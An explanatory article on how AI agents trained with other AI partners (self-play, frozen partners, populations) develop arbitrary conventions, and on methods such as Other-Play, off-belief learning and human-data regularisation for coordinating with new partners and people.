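# What AI agents learn from training with other AI agents instead of people

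## Two possible outcomes of training with artificial partners

An AI system that has to deal with others, for example to play on a team, negotiate a price or hold a conversation, needs partners to practise with. Developers increasingly use other AI systems as these partners instead of people. The system may acquire social competence, meaning skill in dealing with others that carries over to new tasks and new partners, including people. Or it may become very good at dealing with the partners it practised with, but not with anyone else.

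The card game Hanabi is a clear example of the second outcome. Each player sees the other players' cards but not their own, and the players give hints ("these cards are blue") to help one another lay down cards in the right order. The team shares a score of at most 25. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) trained twelve agents by the same method, each in a separate run. An agent averaged 23.97 points with its training partner and 2.52 with agents from the other runs. The score fell because agents from different runs gave the same hint different meanings, each of which works if both players use it. For example, one agent hinted the fifth colour to make its partner discard the first card, while an agent from another run took that hint as a signal to play the second card.

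### Agents, rewards and conventions

In this literature, an agent is a program that repeatedly receives an observation and picks an action. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick actions, usually a neural network whose adjustable numbers, called weights, determine which action it favours in each situation. For a language model, the action is a piece of text. After an action, or at the end of a game, the agent receives a reward, which is a number the designers chose to represent success, such as points scored, a deal closed or a good mark from a judge. Reinforcement learning adjusts the weights by trial and error so that actions that led to more reward become more likely.

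The reward depends only on the interactions that took place. If an agent's partner always interprets a certain hint in an unusual way, the agent earns full reward by using the hint that way, and the reward doesn't show that the habit is unusual.

Such a habit is a convention, one of several equally workable ways to coordinate, and it works only because the others follow it too. *ConventionPlay* (2026) gives the example of driving on the right. Driving on the left would work just as well, but no driver gains by switching alone. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) takes its definition from the philosopher David Lewis, who described a convention as a self-sustaining regularity that settles a choice among alternatives.

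People rely on conventions too. The Hanabi players whom Fukushima and Puphal studied belong to an online community that publishes its system of hints and teaches it to newcomers. So a socially competent agent can use conventions, but it needs ones that its partners share, or some way of coping when they have none in common.

### Three kinds of artificial partner

The simplest arrangement uses a frozen partner, a model whose weights stay fixed while the agent learns. Simulated users are usually frozen partners, with one language model writing the user's turns in a conversation while the assistant learns. The report on the language model Kimi K2.5 describes a coordinating agent that learns to divide a job among as many as 100 frozen sub-agents. A frozen partner is predictable, which makes training steady, but the agent can learn to exploit its fixed quirks.

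In self-play, the agent's partner is a copy of itself. The same policy plays every role, so each change to it changes both the agent and its partner, and the partner shares all the agent's habits, including arbitrary ones.

The third arrangement is a population of partners that learn alongside each other, each with its own weights and updates. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) used a version called population-based training, which trains pairs of agents drawn from the population, records their scores, then replaces the worst performers with altered copies of the best. The population can be as small as two agents, as in *IB-RL* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026), which trained a simulated car seller and a simulated customer together, with separate weights and rewards.

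These arrangements are easy to confuse because "population" can also mean a collection of frozen models. In *PopGen*, Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026) had a language model write a varied set of partners as computer code, then trained one agent against these fixed partners. Fictitious co-play, a common method, saves snapshots of self-play agents at different stages of training and trains a new agent against them. Some systems combine the arrangements. Wang and colleagues paired the current seller with the current customer in most training conversations, and replaced one of them with an older version in the rest.

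Developers have practical reasons to train agents with artificial partners. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) point out that access to human users is often limited, whereas simulation is cheap, scales up easily and spares people from dealing with half-trained models. For Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, Carroll and colleagues collected about 16 games between people, or some 18,000 time steps, per kitchen layout. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) ran a simulated version at up to 10 million steps a minute on a single graphics processor, fast enough to produce 18,000 steps in about a tenth of a second, and trained each agent for 3 billion steps.

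### How each agent's behaviour becomes the other's training data

A toy game called Cat and Dog shows what happens when both sides learn. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which one player, Alice, sees a cat or a dog, and the other, Bob, has to name the animal from behind a wall. The pair gains 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong. Alice can remove the wall by giving up 5 of the pair's points, or switch a light on or off without losing any. She can also end the game at once, which earns the pair 1 point, and Bob can decline to guess, which earns them half a point.

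Suppose that early in training Alice, by chance, turns the lamp on slightly more often for cats. Answering "cat" when the lamp is on then earns Bob a slightly higher score than answering "dog", so Bob's next update makes "cat" more likely. Lighting the lamp for a cat now earns Alice a higher score than before, so Alice's next update strengthens the habit. After enough rounds the pair has a complete code and scores 10 every time. If Alice had instead started by lighting the lamp slightly more often for dogs, the same process would have produced the opposite code with the same score.

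This is the basic feedback loop. In self-play, it runs within a single set of weights. A frozen partner breaks the loop, because Alice adapts to Bob's habits while Bob's stay the same. With two separate learners, the loop runs in full and each must adapt to a partner that keeps changing, which can make training unstable. Wang and colleagues therefore brought back older versions and updated the customer only half as often as the seller.

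In every arrangement, the reward rises as the partners learn to coordinate. The increase is the same whether they coordinate through a private code or in a way an outsider would understand.

### Telling efficiency from competence

Let J(a, b) be the average score when agent a plays with agent b. If the game has two different seats, researchers average the scores from both seatings. An agent is efficient inside its population if J(a, a) is high, or if J(a, f) is high when it trained with a frozen partner f. It is competent to the extent that J(a, b) stays high for partners b that had no part in its training.

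To measure this, researchers train several agents separately, pair each one with itself and with every other agent, and enter the scores in a square table. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard calculation. The self-play score is the mean of the diagonal, which holds each agent's score with itself. The cross-play score is the mean of all other entries. The gap is the self-play score minus the cross-play score, which in the Hanabi case was 23.97 − 2.52 = 21.45 points.

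The Cat and Dog game shows how the gap arises. Suppose one training method always produces agents that use the light as a code, with "on" meaning cat in half of the runs and dog in the other half. Each agent scores 10 when paired with itself. Two agents from different runs agree half of the time, scoring 10, and disagree the other half, scoring −10, so their average is 0. A second method produces agents that always remove the wall, and a third produces agents that always end the game at once.

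| What the training method produces | Average score with itself | Average score with an agent from another run | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A light code, half of the runs each way | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Removing the wall | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Ending the game at once | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A developer who looks only at the first column of scores will choose the light codes, which work worst with new partners. The last row shows that agents can also have no gap because they do badly with everybody, so a small gap does not guarantee the high cross-play score that competence requires. Poor scores with every partner also occur outside toy games. In Hanabi, one of the alternative methods that Hu and colleagues tried produced agents that scored 1.04 with themselves and 1.06 with others.

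A low J(a, b) doesn't always count against a, because the partner may be weak. Carroll and colleagues therefore trained another agent directly with the test partner and used its score as a "gold standard", an estimate of what a good teammate could achieve with that partner. It is fairer to compare J(a, b) with this score than with J(a, a), which a team with a weak player often can't reach.

It also matters which partners b are, and how many. Wang and colleagues trained a negotiating model against a frozen DeepSeek model. It reached agreement in 86.4% of cases with that partner and 88.4% with GLM-5.2, which it had never encountered, but only 46.2% with a copy of itself. The copy was also an unfamiliar partner, because the model had trained against a frozen one, so testing with GLM-5.2 alone would have made the model seem more competent with new partners than it was.

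The gap is not always large. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) reports that self-play driving agents from five separate runs did about as well with each other as with copies of themselves. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) had language models write their policies as code and improve them using only self-play scores, and these policies achieved the best cross-play results on two benchmarks. But clashes can occur even without joint training. When Hayler and colleagues had off-the-shelf language models play Cat and Dog, Gemini 3 Pro used a lit lamp for "cat", GPT-5.2 read it as "dog", and each model described its own choice in its written reasoning as the usual or natural one.

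### Four tests, from weakest to strongest

**A new AI partner.** The easiest test pairs agents from separate runs of one training method. Success is called zero-shot coordination, because the agents have never practiced together. Hu and colleagues justify the test as a filter, on the grounds that an agent that fails with partners trained by its own method is unlikely to manage with anyone else, let alone people. Passing is much weaker evidence, since agents trained by the same method may share its biases. A harder version, which *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) calls inter-algorithm cross-play, uses partners trained by a different method. Wolski and colleagues simulated an intermediate case, in which independent teams follow the same recipe but write their own code. They varied technical details of one method in one game and found almost no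 difference in scores, with pairs averaging 4.89 points across runs of the same implementation and 4.85 across different implementations.

An agent may work well with many partners but still depend on the one setting in which it trained with them. Jha and colleagues therefore define the score in terms of the partner, the agent and the task. In their simplest game, two players on a grid earn points by standing on two different green squares. Training with varied partners can teach an agent to go up when the other goes down, but that rule no longer helps if the squares move slightly. Agents that had trained with varied partners on a single layout did poorly on altered layouts. Testing an agent on a new task with an unfamiliar partner distinguishes general skill from a routine learned for one layout, though the partners are still artificial.

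A **human proxy** is a model fitted to records of human play that stands in for a person. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) built proxies for Hanabi because tests with people are costly and hard to reproduce. They first trained a network to imitate the moves in more than 100,000 human games, then improved it through self-play with a penalty for straying from the imitation. The resulting proxies are cheap to use and identical for every research team, but they inherit the gaps in their data. Fukushima and Puphal trained a simpler imitator on 1,700 games and checked which human conventions it reproduced. It reproduced the most common one, but not hints that point to a card other than the one they touch. After such colour hints, people's plays failed 61 percentage points less often than the literal information predicted, while the imitator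 showed no such advantage. This imitator was much cruder than the proxies of Dizdarević and colleagues, so the result shows a risk but does not measure the error in those proxies. For assistants, a second user simulator that played no part in training can serve as a similar stand-in.

**Testing with a real person** directly measures what the other tests only estimate, and those estimates can be far off. Hu and colleagues picked a self-play Hanabi agent that scored 20.99 with agents from other runs, close to its 23.99 with itself. Members of a board game club averaged 9.15 with it. Their inexperience does not explain all of that drop, because the same people averaged 15.75 with a different agent. Proxies can also exaggerate the differences between training methods. Carroll and colleagues found the same ranking of methods with real people as with their human proxy, but smaller differences between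 the methods. Tests with people tend to be small, and their results may not apply to other kinds of players. For example, experienced players from the online Hanabi community have all learned the same published system, which makes them different partners from someone who has just read the rules.

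## Theory: why self-play leaves the choice of convention to chance

Self-play has produced programs that beat the best people at chess, Go and poker without training against them. Hanabi agents that learned in much the same way failed when paired with agents from a separate training run. In a contest between two opponents, it doesn't matter which equilibrium an agent has learned. But when partners share a goal, as in Hanabi, an agent needs to play the same equilibrium as its partner, and self-play gives it no way to find out which one that is.

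### The guarantee in two-player zero-sum games

A game is zero-sum if whatever one player wins, the other loses. Suppose such a game has two equilibria, (a₁, b₁) and (a₂, b₂), and let u(a, b) be the first player's average winnings. At an equilibrium neither player gains by changing strategy alone. The first player therefore can't gain by moving from a₁ to a₂ while the other plays b₁, and the second can't gain by moving from b₂ to b₁ while the other plays a₂. Applying this reasoning twice gives a chain:

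u(a₁, b₁) ≥ u(a₂, b₁) ≥ u(a₂, b₂) ≥ u(a₁, b₂) ≥ u(a₁, b₁)

The chain starts and ends with the same value, so all four values are equal. An agent that learned the first equilibrium can therefore play against one that learned the second, and neither does worse than in training. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trace this result to the mathematician John Nash and call such strategies interchangeable.

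Opponents who don't play an equilibrium strategy can't hurt the agent either. If self-play converges, it converges to an equilibrium, and Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, note that every equilibrium strategy in these games is a minimax strategy, which makes the worst possible result as good as it can be. In a balanced game, this means the agent won't lose on average against any opponent, though it may win less from a weak opponent than a strategy tailored to that opponent would.

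The guarantee requires exactly two players with opposed interests. Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe, is zero-sum overall, but a player can hardly win without cooperating with some of the others. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) studied the variant without conversation. An earlier program, DORA, had learned by self-play without human data and reached superhuman strength in a two-player version. In the full game it played well with copies of itself and badly with anyone else. Bakhtin and colleagues entered it in a tournament in which each game had one program and six people. DORA averaged 13% of the points, compared with an even share of 14.3%, and ranked 32nd of the 43 participants who played at least five games.

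### The lever game

When the players want the same thing, the chain of inequalities fails because the second player no longer tries to make u small. Treutlein and colleagues give the example of robots that meet head-on and can swerve left, swerve right or slow down. Both swerving left is one equilibrium, and both swerving right is another. Each self-play run settles on one side at random, so robots from separate runs crash half of the time. Game theorists call the choice among several equilibria the equilibrium selection problem, and it becomes harder if the players prefer different equilibria.

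Hu and colleagues reduced the problem to a game with ten levers. Two players each pull one without communicating and score only if they pull the same lever. If every lever pays 1 point, strangers can do no better than pull at random, which earns 1/10 of a point on average. In a second version, one lever pays 0.9 and the other nine still pay 1.

Self-play trains a pair of policies to agree on one of the nine better levers, which scores 1. Which of the nine they settle on depends on the random start of training. Two agents from separate runs therefore agree with probability 1/9 and score about 0.11 on average. They would score 0.9 every time if both pulled the 0.9 lever, but self-play never selects it because, within a single training run, it scores less than agreeing on one of the other nine. Hu and colleagues got these results in their experiments, with 30 runs for each method.

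Training with more partners doesn't solve this. If an agent trains with a large collection of self-play agents, each partner pulls one of the nine better levers, so the 0.9 lever earns the agent nothing. As Treutlein and colleagues point out, the agent ends up choosing at random among the nine, which is the best response to partners that were themselves unprepared for strangers.

### Other-Play: training with a relabelled copy

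The nine better levers differ only in name, and strangers have no shared reason to prefer one of them. Hu and colleagues built this idea into training. They consider every way of renaming the states, actions and observations of a game that leaves its rules and rewards unchanged. In the lever game these are the 362,880 ways of shuffling the nine equal levers. The tenth has to stay in place, since its payoff differs. Write Φ for the set of these relabellings, and φ(π²) for the partner's policy after relabelling φ. Self-play looks for the pair of policies that maximises

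J(π¹, π²),

the average score of the pair. Other-Play maximises

E[J(π¹, φ(π²))], with φ drawn at random from Φ.

The partner is still a copy of the agent, but one that may have settled every arbitrary choice differently.

Suppose both players pull the 0.9 lever with probability p and otherwise pull one of the nine. Shuffling makes the partner's choice among the nine random, however fixed it was before, so two players who both choose from the nine match 1/9 of the time. The Other-Play score is

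0.9p² + (1 − p)²/9.

The expected score equals 1/9 at p = 0 and peaks at 0.9 at p = 1. Other-Play therefore selects the 0.9 lever, and the agent scores 0.9 both with itself and with a partner from another run. This lever would still be the better choice with a much lower payoff, as long as the payoff was above 1/9.

In larger games, developers can add the method to ordinary self-play by giving each agent its own random relabelling at the start of every training game. In Hanabi, Hu and colleagues shuffled the five colours, which allows 120 relabellings. A private code in which "red" means one thing and "blue" another then fails in training, since one player's red may be the other's blue. The agent that averaged 15.75 points with board game club members was trained this way. In the Cat and Dog game, swapping the two animals has the same effect. The lamp code then averages 0 even in training,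 so removing the wall becomes the best policy.

Hu and colleagues also argue that designers should adopt the method. Several firms might build self-driving cars that will meet on the road, without being able to agree on driving policies beforehand. If one firm trains with Other-Play, the others can't do better than to use it too, and no other stable choice of training method would give them a higher score. The proof assumes that Other-Play has a single best policy in each game, which isn't true in general.

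A more practical difficulty is that someone has to list the relabellings. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) found no universal list for their cooking game, because the symmetries change with the kitchen. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) describes a way to learn relabellings from experience with the game. The method looks for relabellings that preserve the average score of policies. This requirement is looser than preserving all the rules, so it yields a larger set.

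*High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) presents an approach that doesn't need the list. Many training methods give agents a small bonus for acting unpredictably, so that they keep exploring. Forkel and colleagues proved, for policies stored as a simple table and an idealised form of training, that a large enough bonus leads every run to the same policy, and that this policy treats equivalent options alike. In their example, two players each choose A, B or C. They score 2 if both choose A or both choose B, −2 if one chooses A and the other B, and 1 if either chooses C. With a small bonus, half of the runs can end in A and half in B, for an average score of 0 when agents from different runs are paired. Above a threshold, all runs favour C, and the developer can remove the leftover randomness after training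 by always taking the most likely action.

A single answer isn't necessarily a good one, though. Forkel and colleagues built another small game in which the policy is provably worse than the best one that treats equivalent options alike. In the Yokai learning environment, a bonus large enough to make all the runs agree produced an extremely poor policy.

### Off-belief learning: ignoring what a partner might have meant

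Relabelling removes only the conventions that treat equivalent things differently. Hu and colleagues found that one Hanabi agent trained with Other-Play used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". This convention is arbitrary, but it survives shuffling the colours because it treats them all the same.

*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) examines how an agent interprets its partner's actions. In Hanabi, a player who is told that a card is green knows it is green, whoever gives the hint. The hint can also mean "and you can play it now", but only if the players share that understanding. In ordinary self-play, the agent learns both meanings from the same partner, and the second can be anything that works.

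Off-belief learning starts from a fixed base policy, π₀, and trains a new one, π₁. When the agent works out what the hidden cards may be, it assumes that everyone has followed π₀ up to now. When it works out what will happen next, it assumes that everyone will follow π₁. The value of a position, given the history h that the agent has observed, is therefore

V(h) = E[V^π₁(s)], with the hidden situation s drawn as if π₀ had produced h.

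If π₀ acts completely at random, a partner's choice of action carries no message. Only facts that the game itself reveals count.

The calculation for the Cat and Dog game starts with Bob's decision and works back to Alice's. When Bob sees a lit lamp, guessing is worth 0 on average, because an Alice acting at random would have lit it as often for a cat as for a dog. He therefore takes the half point for declining to guess. If the wall is gone, he can see the animal and name it correctly. Alice therefore expects 0.5 from using the lamp, 1 from ending the game at once, and 10 − 5 = 5 from removing the wall, so she removes the wall in every run.

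Limiting π₀ to the past matters. An older approach, the cognitive hierarchy, trains an agent as the best response to a random partner and then repeats the step. If Bob will guess at random whatever he sees, Alice gains nothing by giving up 5 points to show him the animal, so she ends the game and takes 1 point. At higher levels of the hierarchy, the agents in the experiment adopted arbitrary lamp codes and never learned to show Bob the animal.

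For a given base policy, off-belief learning has exactly one solution. The last decision in a game depends only on beliefs that π₀ fixes, the decision before it depends on those beliefs and the last decision, and so on back to the start. Chance in training therefore doesn't affect which policy is learned, except through errors in the learning itself. In Hanabi, the policy trained on a random base scored 20.92 of 25 points when playing with itself, which gives an idea of how well players can do without conventions. Developers can also repeat the process with π₁ as the new base. The second agent reads a hint as coming from someone who shares useful facts, so it can infer more from it. After four rounds, the self-play score was 24.10. The agents had developed conventions by then, but each round had derived them from the previous round's policy.

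Off-belief learning depends on players taking turns. When players make a single simultaneous move, there are no past actions to interpret, so the method becomes ordinary self-play. *Expected Return Symmetries* reports that it fails completely in the lever game. *Off-Belief Learning* suggests treating simultaneous moves as if one player moved first in secret, but this doesn't help with the levers. Against a first player who pulled at random, each of the nine better levers is worth 0.1 to the second player, and the tenth is worth 0.09. The second player therefore picks at random among the nine, the first player's best reply is to do the same, and their expected score is again 1/9.

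### Ties that the rules cannot break

Treutlein and colleagues showed that Other-Play can leave a choice to chance even when it has a complete list of relabellings. Their game has two levers and two rounds. In each round, the players gain 1 point if they pull the same lever and lose 1 if they don't. After the first round, each player sees which lever the other pulled.

In the first round, each player picks a lever at random. If they match, they can coordinate in the second round by both repeating their lever or both switching to the other one. If they don't match, they pick at random again. Either plan earns 2 points half of the time and averages −1 the rest of the time, for an overall average of 0.5, and both are optimal under Other-Play. But if one player repeats and the other switches after a match, they are certain to mismatch in the second round, and the pair averages −0.5 overall.

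In the experiment, Other-Play learned both plans about equally often. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that such ties, rather than imperfect training, may explain why basic Other-Play agents in Hanabi still scored about 8 points lower when paired with each other than when paired with copies of themselves.

Their remedy is to train up to 32 candidates and keep the one that ranks highest under a fixed scoring function, for which they used a neural network with random weights. They proved that this method is optimal for the formal problem, but then argued against the formal problem itself, because designers who agree on the same random scoring function have already established an arbitrary convention, which zero-shot coordination was supposed to do without. A preference for simple plans would be easier to defend, and it would favour repeating over switching. But "simple" has no single definition,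 and in another of their games every plan that is optimal under Other-Play gives one player a special role for no apparent reason.

*Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) makes a related criticism. If several objects in a scene are equivalent, removing the arbitrary conventions still leaves the agents with no way to know which object to coordinate around. The paper proposes using a cue from the situation, namely what both agents are attending to.

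### Conventions that people could have chosen differently

Human partners add a further difficulty because they already follow a convention. For example, a simulated road network with no traffic law has the same rules and rewards as its mirror image, so a method that uses only those rules and rewards must learn to drive on the left as often as on the right. Each country drives on one side, so on average half of the runs will be wrong for it. In general, if people follow one of n equivalent conventions, a method that uses only the rules and rewards will match them in at most one of every n runs on average.

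The number n can be large. Lerer and Peysakhovich used a small language game in which a speaker tells a listener which of three landmarks to go to by sending one of 20 symbols. There are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 ways to assign a different symbol to each landmark. For a full language, the number is too large to count. Bakhtin and colleagues observe that self-play in a game with free conversation would almost certainly not produce English, even with infinite computing power.

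An agent can sometimes avoid choosing a convention. For example, the robots can slow down, and Alice can remove the wall. Other-Play and off-belief learning find policies of this kind, which are reasonable to use with a stranger. But the agent loses whatever the convention would have added, and the language game has no option that works without a convention.

People meeting as strangers use names, positions and shared background as well as the rules. In a well-known example from the economist Thomas Schelling, two friends who have lost each other in New York must guess where to meet. A place that stands out to both of them is a focal point. Hu and colleagues deliberately exclude such clues by giving their players no shared labels. Two people facing a row of ten real levers might both choose the first one and score 1. An Other-Play agent paired with one of them would choose the 0.9 lever and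 score nothing.

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) identifies when focal points work reliably by grouping options that look alike to a player into classes. If exactly one option is alone in its class, as the 0.9 lever is, players will agree on it even if they have different ideas of what stands out. Otherwise, they need to rank the classes the same way or get lucky.

Language models can at least reason about what others might find natural. Hayler and colleagues gave DeepSeek V3.2 a one-move game in which eleven combinations of actions paid the maximum, nine of them along a diagonal from 2 to 10. The model chose 6, the middle of the diagonal, and called meeting in the middle a common human convention. Its guess about people came from text that people wrote, so it doesn't show that their conventions can be worked out from the rules alone. An experiment would be needed to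 find out whether people would choose 6.

### Steering self-play with a small sample of behaviour

Before Other-Play and off-belief learning, Lerer and Peysakhovich proposed letting the agent watch the group it will join. The sample can be small because it only has to show which equilibrium the group uses. A few glimpses of traffic won't teach an agent to drive, but they are enough to show which side of the road people use, and the agent can learn the rest through self-play.

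The method, observationally augmented self-play, trains a whole group of agents in simulation and gives each of them two goals. Agent i maximises

J_i(π) + λ Σ log π_i(a | s),

where the sum runs over the observed pairs of a situation s and the action a that someone in agent i's role took in it. The first term is the usual reward. The second grows as the agent becomes more likely to act as the observed group did, and λ sets its weight.

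Lerer and Peysakhovich tested this in three games:

- **Traffic.** Ten agents crossed a grid to reach their goals and lost points for collisions. Across 20 self-play runs, some groups learned to keep left and others to keep right. Twenty observations, two for each agent, were enough to bring a newcomer into line with an existing group. Imitating the same 20 observations without self-play didn't produce a competent driver.
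- **Language.** Imitation alone was enough for the speaker, who only has to learn three symbols. The listener also has to navigate, and imitation failed badly there, while the combined method reached high scores with relatively few observations.
- **Stag Hunt.** Two players could each collect plants worth 1 point, or step on a stag together for 5 points each. Ordinary self-play never learned to hunt, because hunting pays nothing until the partner does it too. With a moderate number of observations of hunters, the combined method often did learn it, and scored higher than agents that had trained together without the data.

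A theorem partly explains this success. An equilibrium's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which training leads to it. Lerer and Peysakhovich studied a simplified form of training in which two players take turns adopting the best response to each other, and they used the observations only to set the starting policies. They proved that the observations never shrink the basin of the observed convention and that some observations enlarge it.

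The proof requires that this process always settles down, and that an agent gains more from following a convention the more closely its partner follows it. Forcing agents to match the data throughout training, instead of only at the start, can backfire by creating new equilibria. Suppose five agents choose A or B, and each earns a point for every other agent that chose the same. If matching the data forces one agent to choose A, a new equilibrium appears in which the other four choose B.

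The method also assumes that the future partners already play some equilibrium. This was true by construction in all three experiments, because the "existing group" consisted of agents that had finished their own training. But people make mistakes, differ in skill and may follow several conventions at once, in which case no single equilibrium fits the sample.

Bakhtin and colleagues tested a related method, which used much more human data, with real people in Diplomacy. They first trained a model to imitate human games, then ran self-play with a penalty for straying from that model. Two versions of their agent, Diplodocus, averaged 27% and 26% in the tournament where DORA averaged 13%, and ranked first and third. The human players ranged from beginners to experts, so the method doesn't seem to require an exact equilibrium among the partners. The margins of error were about 4 percentage points,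 so the results don't show that Diplodocus is stronger than the best people.

The same work shows that it matters how long the human data stays in use. *Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions* (2020) argues that starting self-play from a model trained on such data can only improve the chances of learning the right convention. That may be true, but the improvement can be slight. In games among a varied set of programs, DORA scored 13%. A version that started from human imitation and then trained without the penalty scored 15%, and its play moved away from human play as training went on. The two Diplodocus agents, which kept the penalty throughout, scored 28% and 29%.

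The amount of human data needed probably depends on the task. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) varied the amount for simulated driving. They trained imitators on 10 minutes to 30 hours of recorded driving, and used each one to restrain a self-play agent over 20 billion training steps. They then tested the agents among road users that replayed recorded human movements. Agents trained without human data caused a collision in 2.1% of trips. The rate fell to 1.4% with 10 minutes of data and 0.7% with 30 minutes, but 30 hours did not reduce it further. An imitator with 30 minutes of data and no self-play caused collisions in 12.5% of trips.

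This supports the idea that a small sample can steer self-play, with some reservations. The agents trained with 30 minutes of data left the road in 1.4% of trips, compared with 0.6% for those trained without any, so the share of trips completed without a collision or leaving the road hardly changed (96.8% against 96.7%). The recorded drivers also couldn't react, so the test measures whether an agent fits in with human traffic but not how people would respond to it.

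The question is open for Hanabi, whose human conventions are more elaborate, so Dizdarević and colleagues made it a challenge. They deliberately released only 3,079 human games to encourage methods that need little data.

### When several equilibria do and don't lead to failure

Having more than one equilibrium in a cooperative task makes self-play agents fail with people only if training settles on something other than what people do and the mismatch seriously hurts performance. Neither condition always holds. The agents that Cornelisse and colleagues trained without human data completed 96.7% of their trips among recorded drivers. One plausible reason is that the simulator took its roads, starting positions and destinations from real traffic. A car that starts in the right-hand lane with its destination further along that lane has little reason to drive on the left.

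Training can also favour one equilibrium so strongly that chance plays almost no part. In the Stag Hunt, no self-play run reached the hunting equilibrium. Agents that all gather plants coordinate well with each other, so a cross-play test would reveal few problems, but they would fail to cooperate with a partner who hunts.

Self-play agents can fail with new partners even when a game requires no shared convention. Gessler and colleagues showed this with a Button Game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons, which lights a numbered bulb. Whichever button she presses, the bulb's number is odd for one animal and even for the other, so Bob can always work out the animal from the bulb. Self-play agents still failed with partners from other runs, because each Bob had learned only about the bulbs that its own Alice used. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random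 was right with every partner.

The same explanation accounts for much of the trouble that agents from different runs have playing together in Overcooked, a game used in many studies of cooperation with people. Gessler and colleagues collected situations that arose when such agents were paired, then let each agent practise from those situations with its own copy. The agents never trained with agents from other runs, so they couldn't develop a common convention. The table shows the gap between self-play and cross-play scores. Self-play scores range from about 160 to 280 points.

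| Kitchen layout | Gap after ordinary self-play | Gap after practice from varied situations |
|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 0 | 1 |
| Cramped Room | 2 | 4 |
| Forced Coordination | 61 | 8 |
| Counter Circuit | 104 | 44 |
| Coordination Ring | 118 | 71 |

In the first two kitchens, there seem to be few good ways to do the job, and agents from separate runs find compatible ones. In Forced Coordination, the agents' main problem was a lack of experience with unfamiliar situations. Gessler and colleagues conclude the same about the last two kitchens, but much of the gap remained there, and the experiment doesn't show whether conventions or a further lack of experience caused it.

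Agents can fail with people even on a task with one sensible approach, because people don't always take it. Gessler and colleagues tried out older agents that Carroll and colleagues had published for Cramped Room, the simplest kitchen. When a human player left plates on several counters, the agents stopped making progress. Some stood in a corner, and others kept picking up an onion and putting it down again.

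Success depends on conventions when one partner knows something the other needs. In the original Overcooked, both cooks see everything, so they have nothing to tell each other. Gessler and colleagues built new kitchens in which only one cook can see which recipe to prepare. Self-play agents invented signals, such as placing a certain ingredient on the middle counter, but partners they hadn't trained with misread them. Practice from varied situations no longer solved the problem, leaving gaps of 54 to 230 points in all six kitchens. Other-Play reduced the gap in most kitchens but did not close it in any of them.

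In two of these kitchens, an agent cannot fix a solution in advance. The cook who knows the recipe cannot reveal it directly, but both cooks learn whether a delivered dish was correct. Strangers can succeed only by trying a signal, watching the result and settling on a meaning as they play. Gessler and colleagues tested four training methods there, including Other-Play and fictitious co-play, and none averaged more than 23 points with a new partner. Ordinary self-play agents scored 145 and 194 with their own copies.

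## Experiments with learners whose interests conflict

Partners in Hanabi share a goal and fail only because they can't coordinate on how to reach it. In a negotiation or a market, each side can also gain at the other's expense. If both sides are learning, each can teach the other to be greedy or to cooperate. Researchers have studied when each outcome occurs in simple games, bargaining between language models, and simulated markets.

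### A target that moves

Reinforcement learning relies on an action that earned a high reward in the past earning a similar one in the future. This holds when an agent's partner is frozen, but if the partner is also learning, the reward for an action changes as the partner changes. Researchers call this non-stationarity. An agent may spend thousands of games finding the best response to a policy that its partner has already stopped using.

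Best responses can also chase each other in circles. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. The first wins a point from the second if the sides match and loses one if they differ. Let x be the first player's probability of showing heads minus its probability of showing tails, and let y be the same for the second player. The first player then wins xy on average, and the second wins −xy. The only equilibrium is x = y = 0, where both choose at random. Suppose both players update at the same time, each taking a small step δ in the direction that would raise its own winnings if the other stood still:

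x → x + δy  and  y → y − δx

If the second player favours heads, the first moves towards heads. The second then moves towards tails, and the first follows. Their strategies spiral away from the equilibrium, because x² + y² grows by a factor of 1 + δ² with every step. Training therefore doesn't converge, so self-play's guarantee for two-player zero-sum games, which requires convergence, doesn't apply.

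### Why ordinary updates lead to defection

When both players could gain by cooperating, the updates can still settle on a bad outcome. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) uses a version in which two players who cooperate get 3 points each, and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

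Let p be the agent's probability of cooperating and q its partner's. The agent's average score is

V(p, q) = 1 + 4q − p − pq.

If q stays fixed, a small increase in p lowers the agent's score by (1 + q) times that amount, so the agent always gains by cooperating less. Suppose both players start at 0.9, where each scores 2.89. An agent that lowers p to 0.8 expects to score 3.08. But its partner makes the same calculation, and when both drop to 0.8, each scores 2.76. If one agent then dropped to 0.7 alone, it would score 2.94, but both drop and each scores 2.61. This continues until both always defect and score 1. The loss at each step comes from the partner's change, and the agent's update doesn't account for any connection between that change and the agent's own behaviour.

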